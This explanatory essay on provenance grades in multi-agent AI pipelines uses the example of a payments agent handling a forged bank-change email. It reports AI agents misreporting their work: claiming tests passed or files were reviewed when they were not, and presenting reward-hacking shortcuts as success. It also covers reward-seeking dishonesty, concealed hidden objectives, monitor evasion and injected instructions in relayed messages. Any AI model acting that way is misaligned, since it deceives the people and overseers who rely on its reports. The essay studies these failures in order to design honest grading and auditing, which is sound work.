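With a gain of 1, a loss of 20 and a deduction of 0.1 for calling, the agent should call whenever p is between 10 and 99.5 per cent. The 95 per cent threshold applies only when no check is available. If the agent can make such a call, it should be more than 99.5 per cent sure before it pays without calling. The calendar entry matters much less. If getting it right or wrong changes the outcome by only 0.05, the deduction for calling is larger than anything the call could save.

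*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, gives models four choices: act, ask for authorisation, request information or refuse. The model should request information when it lacks a necessary fact, and ask for authorisation when it has the facts but needs the user's permission. An unverified account number is a missing fact, so the agent should request information. If it asks its manager for permission instead, and the manager clicks "approve" after reading the same digest, the agent has permission to pay but no better evidence about who owns the account.

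### An auditor that repeated the agents' conclusions

So far the recipient has weighed the evidence correctly, but in practice a recipient that is a language model may give too much weight to a relay's conclusion. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured this in a simulated supply chain of six agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution intake and retail intake. Each agent filed a report on its step. Arslan introduced one fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. A separate model, the auditor, then had to identify the step where the fault had entered.

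Arslan had originally set out to test the preregistered hypothesis that agents told they shared responsibility would raise the alarm less often than agents told they were individually responsible, and that this gap would widen as the chain was divided among more companies. The gap did not detectably widen. With 345,600 requests for each of the two models that ran the chains, the estimated widening was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both confidence intervals included zero.

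In 95 per cent of the episodes where the auditor, Qwen3-30B, read the agents' reports, it named an origin that at least one agent had proposed. This worked well when the true origin was among the proposals, but in 59.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 Mini episodes it wasn't, and in those the auditor found the true origin only 4.1 per cent of the time. A random guess among the five steps would have been right 20 per cent of the time, and always naming the same step could have reached 31 per cent.

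Arslan then deleted the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report and kept the agent's alarm, the fault type and the written observations. The table gives the share of episodes in which the auditor found the true origin.

| Model running the chain | Had any agent named the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without the stated origin | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | no | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
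| GPT-4.1 Mini | yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The auditor could therefore find many of these faults, but the agents' wrong conclusions had led it away from them. The stated origin also helped when it was right. In the Claude chains with a correct suggestion, the auditor did better with the full reports than with the raw documentation.

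The deletion test was exploratory, since Arslan designed it after the original plan, but it has held up well. When Arslan reran both versions in random order, the gain for the GPT chains was 41.3 points, almost the same as before. Some of the gain for the Claude chains may have come from reports that still named the true step or company in their free text. Without those episodes, the gain fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points, which is still large.

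Arslan also tested the auditor on episodes with no fault. In 7,996 of them every agent stayed silent, and the auditor never alleged a fault. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of the GPT episodes and 62.6 per cent of the Claude ones. The auditor's instructions also affected its accuracy. It found the fault's origin in 26.0 per cent of the GPT episodes when the prompt stated that there was a fault, and in 38.2 per cent when the prompt left open whether there was one.

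### When to withhold a conclusion

Arslan expresses the overall effect of removing the stated origin as

Δ = P(wrong) · Δ|wrong + P(correct) · Δ|correct

P(wrong) is the share of episodes in which no agent named the true origin, and Δ|wrong is the change in accuracy in those episodes. The other two terms are the same quantities for correct suggestions. For the Claude chains, 27 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, so

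0.27 × 26.7 − 0.73 × 9.0 ≈ +0.6 points

which is close to the overall change of 0.3 points that Arslan reports. For the GPT chains, the formula gives a gain of about 18.6 points, but the overall accuracy that Arslan reports rose by only 9.5, from 26.0 to 35.5 per cent. The overall figures presumably cover a different set of episodes.

The formula also gives a break-even point. With the GPT figures, showing a correct suggestion gains 14.7 points and showing a wrong one loses 41.2. This is the action threshold again, with B = 14.7 and C = 41.2. The auditor should see the agents' suggestions only if they are right in more than

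41.2 / (14.7 + 41.2) ≈ 74 per cent

of episodes. The Claude figures give about 75 per cent. A company could estimate how often its own agents are right by testing them on cases with known answers, provided that those cases resemble its daily work.

These break-even points don't carry over to other settings. Arslan repeated the test in a software delivery chain, where six vendors handled source intake, building, testing, code analysis, security scanning and release. Removing wrong suggestions raised accuracy from 6.8 to 54.5 per cent in the GPT chains and from 11.5 to 72.6 per cent in the Claude chains. Removing correct ones changed accuracy by −1.7 and +4.0 points respectively, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Arslan attributes this to the software records containing enough evidence to locate the fault without help. But the interval for the GPT chains runs from −13.8 to +9.9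 points, so a loss of accuracy as large as the one in the Claude supply chains can't be ruled out.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained between 8.5 and 39.0 points in the supply chain when Arslan removed wrong suggestions. Removing correct suggestions lowered their scores by 1.5 to 30.0 points. GPT-5 scored 28.1 per cent on the GPT chains once the wrong suggestion was gone, compared with 45.2 per cent for the much smaller Qwen model.

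For the payments agent, "DKIM none" is an observation, while "approved by the finance director" and grades such as "sender established" are conclusions. Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a system can withhold the conclusions from the component that is supposed to check them. The payments agent could first judge the email from the mail server's results and the original text, and only then read the summarising agent's view. Nobody has tested that order on payments, and both of Arslan's environments were synthetic. But it would take little effort, and it would at least show when the two judgements differ.

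### Approvals that arrive through another agent

Suppose the digest also contains the line "Our finance manager has approved payment to the new account". The payments agent could treat this as the manager's approval and pay, or as a report that the manager approved, which has a probability like any other claim. Treating it as a report doesn't mean ignoring it. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that the manager said so, that may be enough to prepare a draft payment, which someone can delete, but not to send the money.

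OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes roughly this approach. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text and messages from assistants and tools have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can delegate authority to such a source. For example, someone who asks for a new software feature probably wants the model to follow the project's instruction files.

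When it isn't clear whether the user meant to delegate authority, the rules depend on the stakes. The model may follow a tool's instruction if it is clearly intended and low-risk, but should ask for clarification if it might be intended and could have serious side effects. If an instruction's provenance is unclear, the model should ask for confirmation before taking any potentially harmful action. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, which now contains directions to disable two-factor authentication. The model should stop and ask, even though the user delegated authority to that page. A model that hands work to sub-agents must also keep them within the scope the user agreed to.

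These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to delegation. OpenAI acknowledged in the October edition that its production models did not yet fully follow the document.

The ranking depends on how a developer connects the agents, because software assigns each message its role and the model can't verify that role. If the developer passes the morning digest to the payments agent as a tool result, an instruction copied from the fraudster's email has no authority. If the same digest arrives as a plain user message, the instruction may appear to come from the user. OpenAI advises developers to mark untrusted text explicitly, which would prevent this.

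The rules also deal mainly with instructions, but the fraudster only needs to make a false statement, such as "The supplier has a new bank account." The payments agent already has an instruction from its own company to pay the invoice, so the false statement is enough to send the money to the wrong place. The agent needs the grade to guard against this.

*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether multi-agent systems preserve the user's authorisation, includes a design that relies less on the model's judgement. Software turns the user's original request into a policy and stores it outside the agents' conversation. A separate authorisation centre checks every tool call against that policy, so no handoff can create permission the user never gave. If the request was "pay approved invoices to the accounts on file", the centre would block a payment to the new account however confidently the digest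 described it. In an alternative design, each agent passes on a policy that can only be narrower than the one it received. This design needs no central service when an agent makes a tool call, but if one agent wrongly drops a permission, later agents can't restore it.

For some actions, a high probability that the right people approved is not enough. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the right to pass on a message from the right to authorise an action. For each protected action, such as a payment, it lists sets of people or services whose joint endorsement is sufficient. A company might require either the managing director, or the finance manager and the controller together. Software at the payment tool then checks their signed approvals. A relay's report that both have approved doesn't count, even if it is 99 per cent likely to be true, because the company's rule requires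 the approvals themselves.

Valid approvals don't show that a claim is true either. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* distinguishes the true state, which the acting agent can't observe directly, from the claim it sees, which may be wrong or out of date. If the finance manager signed after reading only the digest, the signature adds no evidence about the account. The payments agent should therefore require both the signatures and a probability above the threshold.

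### What a missing grade should mean

A missing grade can mean that the relay never grades, that software lost the grade, or that an agent left out a bad one. The recipient usually can't tell which. Models tend to assume the explanation that favours the sender. Hu found that when a handoff dropped the "unverified" status of an approval, models working as safety monitors approved risky actions far more often. The effect persisted through summaries, compressed memory and a full chain of agents.

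The recipient should be at least as cautious about acting on a message with a missing grade as on one graded "not checked". Otherwise an agent that has checked nothing could get its message treated better by leaving the grade out. The two cases should still be recorded separately, because they are fixed differently. If the grade is "not checked", someone has to do the check, but if it is missing, the payments agent can first ask the summarising agent for the record, which may already contain the mail server's results. Software should also write "grade missing" into the empty field before the model reads it, so that the gap is visible.

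Adding warnings to the text is less dependable. Hu reports that such repairs worked inconsistently across models and that some made models refuse too often. It seems safer for the payment software to enforce the rule and hold any ungraded change of bank details until someone supplies a grade.

### Low grades and honest senders

Most messages with low grades may still be honest. A small supplier that has never signed its email gets "not checked" for every message, however reliable it is. Suppose the company receives 100 such emails about new accounts and 90 are genuine. With the same gains and losses as before, its choices have these results:

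| What the company does | Result |
|---|---|
| pays on all 100 | 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110 |
| refuses all 100 | 0 |
| rings every supplier first | 90 × 1 − 100 × 0.1 = +80 |

Refusing the changes avoids the fraud, but it also turns away 90 honest suppliers. Calling the suppliers to check protects the company almost as well and lets the genuine changes through.

Refusing requests with low grades also gives agents a reason to inflate their grades. Suppose the inbox agent's developers judge it by how many genuine payments go through. If "not checked" leads to a refusal, falsely writing "checked" gains the full value of the payment, which is 1. If "not checked" leads only to a call, the false grade gains at most 0.1 by avoiding the call. Telephone companies have a similar reason to inflate the level they give a call when a better level makes the call look more trustworthy. A sharp cut-off makes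 this worse, because an agent whose honest grade falls just short can change the outcome by exaggerating slightly.

Low grades still need to carry some disadvantage, or suppliers would have little reason to sign their messages. The company can pay at once when a change of account is signed and authorised, and make an unsigned change wait for the call. During the call, it can arrange to get the supplier's public key so the next change doesn't have to wait.

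## Training agents to grade honestly

Software can fill in most of a typed record, but a language model must decide which checks to run, judge what it reads and write the sentences that people and other agents rely on. Developers can train the model to do this more reliably, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The choice of reward matters because several obvious ones would lead an agent to inflate or deflate its grades.

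### The behaviour to aim for

The training target follows from the rules for passing on a grade. An honest relay reports the check it actually made, keeps the grade it received unless new evidence justifies a change, and admits when it doesn't know the origin. If someone has deleted the email and its check results, the relay should report "origin unknown", even if the recipient would prefer a definite answer.

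Developers should train agents to use grades with stated criteria, because models don't use ordinary hedging phrases consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think", and checked whether it held elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on other kinds, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that writes "probably" about both an invoice and an email may therefore be more confident about one than the other.

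Percentages have problems too. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared ways of obtaining a model's confidence in multiple-choice answers in seven languages. The model's internal probabilities for the answer options were the best calibrated, and the percentages it stated were the worst. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of the internal probabilities. Good calibration inside the model therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate report, so developers need to score the grade an agent sends.

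### Inability, carelessness and deliberate misreporting

An agent may inflate a grade because it can't trace the claim's origin. A developer can test for this by asking the agent about the origin directly, when it has no message to write and nothing to gain from a particular answer. Jiao and colleagues did so with five-step chains in natural prose, alongside a competing chain that named a different culprit. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and o3 never mistook a relayed report for a first-hand one, while GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku did so for 33 to 55 per cent of relayed reports. Small open models made the opposite mistake and called nearly everything hearsay. An agent that fails such a test needs practice at tracing, or a better model to trace for it. Rewarding honesty alone would not help, because the agent doesn't know the correct grade.

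Another agent may answer the direct question correctly but fail to include that answer in its message, as GPT-4o often did in the handoff test. More practice at tracing would not help this agent. The developer should score the finished message, or have software copy the grade into it.

Deliberate misreporting is the hardest cause of false grades to recognise, because a single false grade looks the same whatever caused it. To test for it, the developer can keep the evidence constant and change what the agent stands to gain. If the inbox agent writes "signature checked" more often when it is penalised for holding a payment, inability and carelessness don't explain the difference. Further practice could make its false grades more plausible, so the developer has to change the reward.

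*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that would raise the score without solving the problem. In 291 of the 681 runs that two judge models labelled as cheating, the agent identified the shortcut in its own write-up and presented it as a successful strategy. This behaviour is hard to classify, but it would be too strong to call it lying, because the agents disclosed the shortcut. A relay makes a similar error if it accurately mentions an unsigned email and then grades the sender as established.

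### Building relay chains with known origins

The training software can reward a correct grade only if it knows the right answer. Real mailboxes seldom provide one, so developers need synthetic messages whose origins they choose themselves. A training chain could work like this:

1. Software creates an email with a known author, a known signature status and a known account number.
2. Simulated relays pass it on. Some copy it exactly, some paraphrase it, some run a real check, and some drop or inflate the grade. Software records what each one did.
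3. The agent in training takes a random position in the chain and receives what a relay there would receive, including access to the checking tools.
4. It writes its message and grades.
5. Software compares each grade with the recorded history.

For testing, Jiao and colleagues generate chains of up to six steps, with up to three rivals that give different answers. A source's position in the chain determines whether its correct label is direct observation, testimony or hearsay. Developers could use the same method to produce training material, as long as they keep separate chains for the final test.

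Each weak case also needs a strong case that looks almost the same. Otherwise the agent might learn that long emails or urgent ones are forged. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made such pairs for a different problem, spotting faulty programs. They changed a working program in one place so that it failed a hidden test. For the bank-account email, the versions might be:

| What changes | Correct grade for the sending domain |
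|---|---|
| the supplier's signature verifies | established |
| there is no signature, and the sending server is not on the supplier's list | not established |
| the signature check times out | check incomplete |
| the mail server's results are missing | unknown |
| a database note copied from the unsigned email gives the same account number | not established, with no second source |

Confident and hesitant wording should appear equally often in every row, because many models judge a source by its tone. Some chains should also include an earlier relay's wrong grade, which the agent can correct by running a check.

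Developers can teach an agent to recognise missing evidence by removing some from its training examples. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that come with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. It removes none, one or both of those two, and always leaves eight paragraphs in total so that their number doesn't reveal whether evidence is missing. The correct response to a gap depends on the task. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a model that lacks information should say so with certainty or attempt an answer with almost no confidence. For provenance, the first response seems better, since an agent can be certain that a record is missing.

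Developers could also turn Cao and Dou's five checks on a relayed record into a reward for passing on a grade intact. The checks ignore differences in capitalization and spacing, so the agent wouldn't lose reward for them. But an accurate copy of a wrong status also passes, and an agent rewarded on these checks alone would lose reward for correcting a fraudulent "verified". The software should therefore reward a changed grade when the history contains a check that supports it.

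It should also score the grade that reaches the end of the chain, since small losses at each relay can add up. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete provenance chain.

Jiao and colleagues, and Cao and Dou, studied provenance directly, but they tested existing models without training any. The training experiments described below concern factual questions, program errors and other kinds of misconduct. They are useful analogies, but they don't establish that the same methods would work on relayed messages.

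### Paying for doubt and for acceptance

A reward for doubt alone would teach an agent to deflate, because it could get a perfect score by marking every message as weak. A reward for acceptance alone would have the opposite fault. LaunderBench's matched controls allow a score that avoids both:

score = share of strong cases accepted − share of weak cases accepted

An agent's score is the share of strong cases it accepts minus the share of weak cases it accepts. An agent that doubts everything or accepts everything scores 0, while one that accepts 90 per cent of the strong cases and 5 per cent of the weak ones scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

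The amounts paid for doubt and acceptance also matter, as Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show. They asked models whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" earned a payment b without any check, because tests can reveal an error but can't prove that there is none. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program really failed. On a faulty program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays, while an honest attempt pays only with the probability p that the model finds a valid input. Honesty pays more on average when

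pr / b > 1

If p = 0.7 and b = 1, r must be greater than about 1.43. An inbox agent would face the same choice if it got a fixed reward for reporting "nothing suspicious", without anyone checking the report, but got a reward for reporting "probably forged" only when it had proof.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings, including logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Just below it, some models recovered because training made them better at finding valid proof before bluffing took over. In a control condition, the reward for the honest verdict was random, with the same average as at the start, so better proof did not increase it. Every control run below the threshold ended in bluffing. This suggests that a reward for doubt should depend on the evidence the agent gives.

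Rewarding doubt too heavily caused deflation. When the ratio pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs by the end of training. When it was 2, they did about as well on correct programs as before training. The same model judges every program, so an adjustment that makes it more likely to label faulty programs "buggy" also makes it more likely to mislabel sound ones. An agent that earns a large bonus for each forgery it finds may likewise start to flag honest suppliers' emails as forged.

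The experiments also provide evidence that a model can misreport something it still represents correctly. Before training a model on one set of logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. After training made the model bluff, the probe could still read the right answer, so more training in logic would not have fixed the problem.

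Known origins help reduce the incentive to bluff, because software can confirm both verdicts and never has to reward an unchecked one. Both answers to the logic puzzles have a proof that software can verify, and when Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs, the models stayed 90 to 99.5 per cent honest throughout. Software can also check both verdicts on training chains with recorded histories. If developers continue training on live mail, where nobody can confirm most good grades, they bring back the incentive to bluff.

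### Scoring a probability

When a grade is a probability, the reward should be highest if the agent reports what it actually believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier score is a common example. If q is the probability the agent reports and a is 1 when the claim turns out to be true and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is

(q − a)²

Suppose the inbox agent believes there is a 0.7 chance that an email came from the supplier. If it reports 0.7, its expected loss is

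0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If it reports 1, it loses nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the expected loss is 0.30. Reporting 0.5 costs 0.25. For any belief p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent's report doesn't affect the first part, and the second is zero only when q = p. Not every plausible rule works this way. If the loss were the distance between q and a, an agent with p = 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 if it reported 0.7 and only 0.30 if it reported 1, so exaggerating would lower its expected loss.

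Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training for correct answers alone gave an accuracy of 63.0 per cent and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1 per cent. On six datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correct answers alone and 0.40 with no training. The improvement only partly carried over to new material, so a relay trained on synthetic emails will probably be less well calibrated on real ones. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of rewards and also takes account of the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

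The Brier loss fails by itself if the model also chooses the answer, because the model can avoid all loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with no reward for correct answers, and its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 0.03 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent for a model rewarded only for correctness.

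A correctness reward prevents this only if the Brier term isn't too heavy. With weight k on the Brier loss, a model that answers honestly with a chance p of being right expects

p − kp(1 − p)

This equals p² when k = 1, which is never negative, but when k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model earns more reward by giving up on harder questions. In the experiment with removed paragraphs, switching from the correctness reward to k = 2 lowered accuracy from 62.7 to 53.0 per cent on easy questions and from 21.0 to 9.6 per cent on hard ones.

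If an agent can choose which provenance claim to grade, it might name an origin it knows is wrong and report a probability of 0. Trainers can mostly avoid this problem by choosing the claim themselves, for example "this email came from supplier.example".

Tan and colleagues also constructed proper scoring rules that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. In theory an honest report is still best under all of them, but the trained models tended towards whichever error was penalised less. It seems better for a bank to keep the grade neutral and let the payments agent set a high threshold for acting than to use a rule that favours underconfidence, because another recipient may use the same grade for a harmless decision.

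### When the recipient's acceptance earns the reward

Developers could undo all this by also rewarding the inbox agent when the payments agent accepts its messages. The extra reward seems reasonable, since a useful message is one that somebody acts on. But suppose acceptance rises in proportion to the reported probability and earns λq on top of the Brier score. The expected reward is then highest at

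q = p + λ/2

With λ = 0.2, an agent that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 0.8. The rule is no longer proper, and the agent inflates every grade by 0.1, up to the top of the scale.

Letter grades have the same problem. Let grade A earn 1 because recipients act on it at once, and let an honest B earn 0.4. An agent that inflates a B to an A gains 0.6. If auditors examine 2 per cent of messages, always recognise an inflated grade and impose a penalty F, the agent expects 1 − 0.02F from inflating. Honesty pays more only if

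1 − 0.02F < 0.4, so F > 0.6 / 0.02 = 30

The penalty for one false A must therefore exceed the full reward for 30 accepted ones. If the auditors recognise only half of the inflated grades, it must exceed the reward for 60. Auditing 10 per cent of messages with perfect accuracy would lower the threshold to the reward for 6.

Such a large, rare penalty is also awkward to train with. GRPO, which Bottman and Oblomkov used with groups of eight, generates several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a 2 per cent audit rate, about 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no audited message (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), and GRPO reinforces inflation in any of these that contain both grades. The groups with audited messages have to outweigh this effect. Standard GRPO also divides each output's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the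 group, which shrinks an unusually large penalty, so a penalty of 30 may not be enough in practice.

Software can check every message in known-origin chains, so the penalty only needs to exceed 0.6. Giving an accurate B the same reward as an accurate A, and leaving the recipient's decision out of the reward, would be safer still. Low audit rates would then matter mainly for live work, where checking every message is impractical.

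### Training models to admit what they did

A relay that has skipped a check could still admit it when asked. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether a model can learn this from very simple examples. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, with a correct answer and with a wrong one. Each example also included a follow-up question about whether the answer was true. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on these 770 examples, learned to reply honestly in both cases.

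They then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, although this cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained one nearly always admitted it. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. In control runs with no hidden objective, the trained model claimed to have one at most 1 per cent of the time.

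The training didn't make the model behave better. It completed the hidden objectives and evaded a monitor about as often as before. An inbox agent trained this way might honestly answer "No, I didn't check the signature" and still skip the check the next day. The analogy is also limited because the hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to reveal text in front of it. An agent that inflates grades out of a habit learned in training has no such text to reveal.

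The balanced examples were probably important, because a model can also confess to things it doesn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits they hadn't been trained to show. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of them, including inventing citations, in 17.5 to 20 per cent of answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. An agent in a relay would make a similar error if it wrote "not checked" after a successful check, making the grade lower than it should be.

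General questions about an agent's habits are much less useful than questions about a particular message. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would act in situations described abstractly, then compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Developers should not rely on an agent's claim that it always verifies signatures. During training, they should ask about one email at a time, so that software can compare the answer with the log of tool calls.

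### Honesty that depends on the expected reward

An agent may grade honestly in training only because it expects honesty to score well. It is indistinguishable from a sincerely honest agent until honesty and scoring well conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created that conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that assigns the reward.

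Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned that the grader rewards honesty while leadership wants the task finished. Both then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest.

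| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended much more on what it predicted would earn a reward. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

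These results are not about provenance, and released models also go through safety training. But they suggest that an inbox agent could pass every training chain and then inflate its grades in live work if it concluded that smooth payments matter most there. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training alone would solve this, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as a sincere one. A developer could still apply their method to provenance. One copy of the agent would read documents in which graders reward stating origins accurately, and another would read documents in which they reward getting messages accepted. A large difference between the two copies' grades would be a warning.

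If models respond as strongly to what they think earns a reward as the late snapshot's 9 per cent suggests, developers should at least make sure that no part of training rewards a false grade, including parts unrelated to provenance.

### Penalties that stop the agent from disclosing

Penalising an agent for what it admits can hide the behaviour without reducing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

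During the run, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention cheating less.

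Google's result concerns a model's reasoning, not its messages to other agents. But penalizing the inbox agent for writing "signature not checked" could similarly teach it to write "checked" or leave out the grade.

The developer can avoid this by scoring the work and the report separately, using the log of tool calls for both. As an illustration, let the agent earn 1 for running a required check and lose 2 if its report doesn't match the log:

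| | Reports "checked" | Reports "not checked" |
|---|---|---|
| The log shows the check | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| The log shows no check | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

A missing grade also counts as a mismatch. An agent that skipped the check has already lost the reward of 1, and admitting this doesn't lower its reward further. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could earn the full reward by logging a check it never did.

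## Checking whether an agent's grades are honest

An agent that graded honestly in training may still inflate its grades after deployment, so a company has to check the grades it relies on. Software can check some grades against records every time the agent sends a message. A person or another model has to judge the rest, which costs more and introduces new errors.

### What software can check

| Question | How to answer it | What answers it |
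|---|---|---|
| Does the signature verify? | run the check again with the public key | software |
| Did a relay change a field it should have copied? | compare the record before and after | software |
| Did the agent run the check it reports, with that result? | find the tool call and its output in the log | software |
| Does the paraphrase keep the meaning? | compare it with the original | a person or a model |
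| Are two sources independent? | trace each one to its origin | software for a known link, judgement for the rest |

Matching origin identifiers show that two sources depend on each other, but different identifiers don't prove that they are independent.

A search of the log also has to look for evidence of the claimed result. In one case from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only file reads and text searches in the test files. A program that looked for the word "test" would have accepted the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "All clean" because a check had finished, although the log line didn't show that the check had found no errors. The paper recommends attaching evidence to each claim and checking the claims one by one before delivery.

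An agent can make a relevant check and still report the result inaccurately. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending businesses in a simulation. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their own bank ledger. In 73 per cent of these cases, the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Software therefore has to compare the claim with what the tool returned, not just confirm that the agent called the tool.

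Auditors can't always tell from the log whether a grade was honest. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives every check of a rule three possible outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. If the log has no field for the result of a signature check, recording more events won't make the case decidable. Auditors should report undecidable cases separately, because counting them as honest would reward a company for keeping poor records.

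### Measuring each kind of error

Suppose the inbox agent grades the sender of every email. An A means that a signature verified against the key on file. A B means that no signature verified but the sending domain passed its checks, and a C means that neither condition held. Auditors then establish the correct grade for 1,000 messages:

| Agent's grade | Correct grade is A | Correct grade is B | Correct grade is C | Total | Share that meets the criteria |
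|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 140 | 7 | 150 | 93% |
| C | 2 | 8 | 770 | 780 | 99% |
| missing | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 | – |

The agent graded 940 messages correctly (94 per cent), but 20 of its 50 As were wrong, and an A is the grade most likely to lead the payments agent to pay without calling the supplier. Overall accuracy obscures these errors because the correct grade for most messages was C. An agent that gave every message a C would be right 81 per cent of the time.

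The three kinds of error need separate rates, each with its own denominator:

- Inflation: 27 of the 964 messages whose correct grade was B or C, or 2.8 per cent.
- Deflation: 13 of the 193 messages whose correct grade was A or B, or 6.7 per cent.
- Dropping: 20 of all 1,000 messages, or 2.0 per cent.

An inflation rate of 2.8 per cent also looks harmless, so auditors should always report the share of correct As beside it.

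A combined error rate can also hide which problem needs fixing. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on 12 models to review folders of files, then compared their reports with the logs. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading, but how they misled varied by model. Grok-4.6 didn't mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in 8. Claude Opus 5 never simply omitted the gap, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61. A compulsory field for unread files would expose omissions but not false claims of full coverage.

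For a chain of agents, auditors need the survival rate, which is the share of messages that reach the final recipient with a correct grade and a link to its basis. They have to follow individual messages to measure it, because the agents' separate rates can be consistent with a wide range of survival rates for the whole chain, as they were in Cao and Dou's single-model chains. A relay that runs a new check may rightly change a grade, so auditors should compare the final grade with the one the evidence supports at that point.

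### Messages of known origin

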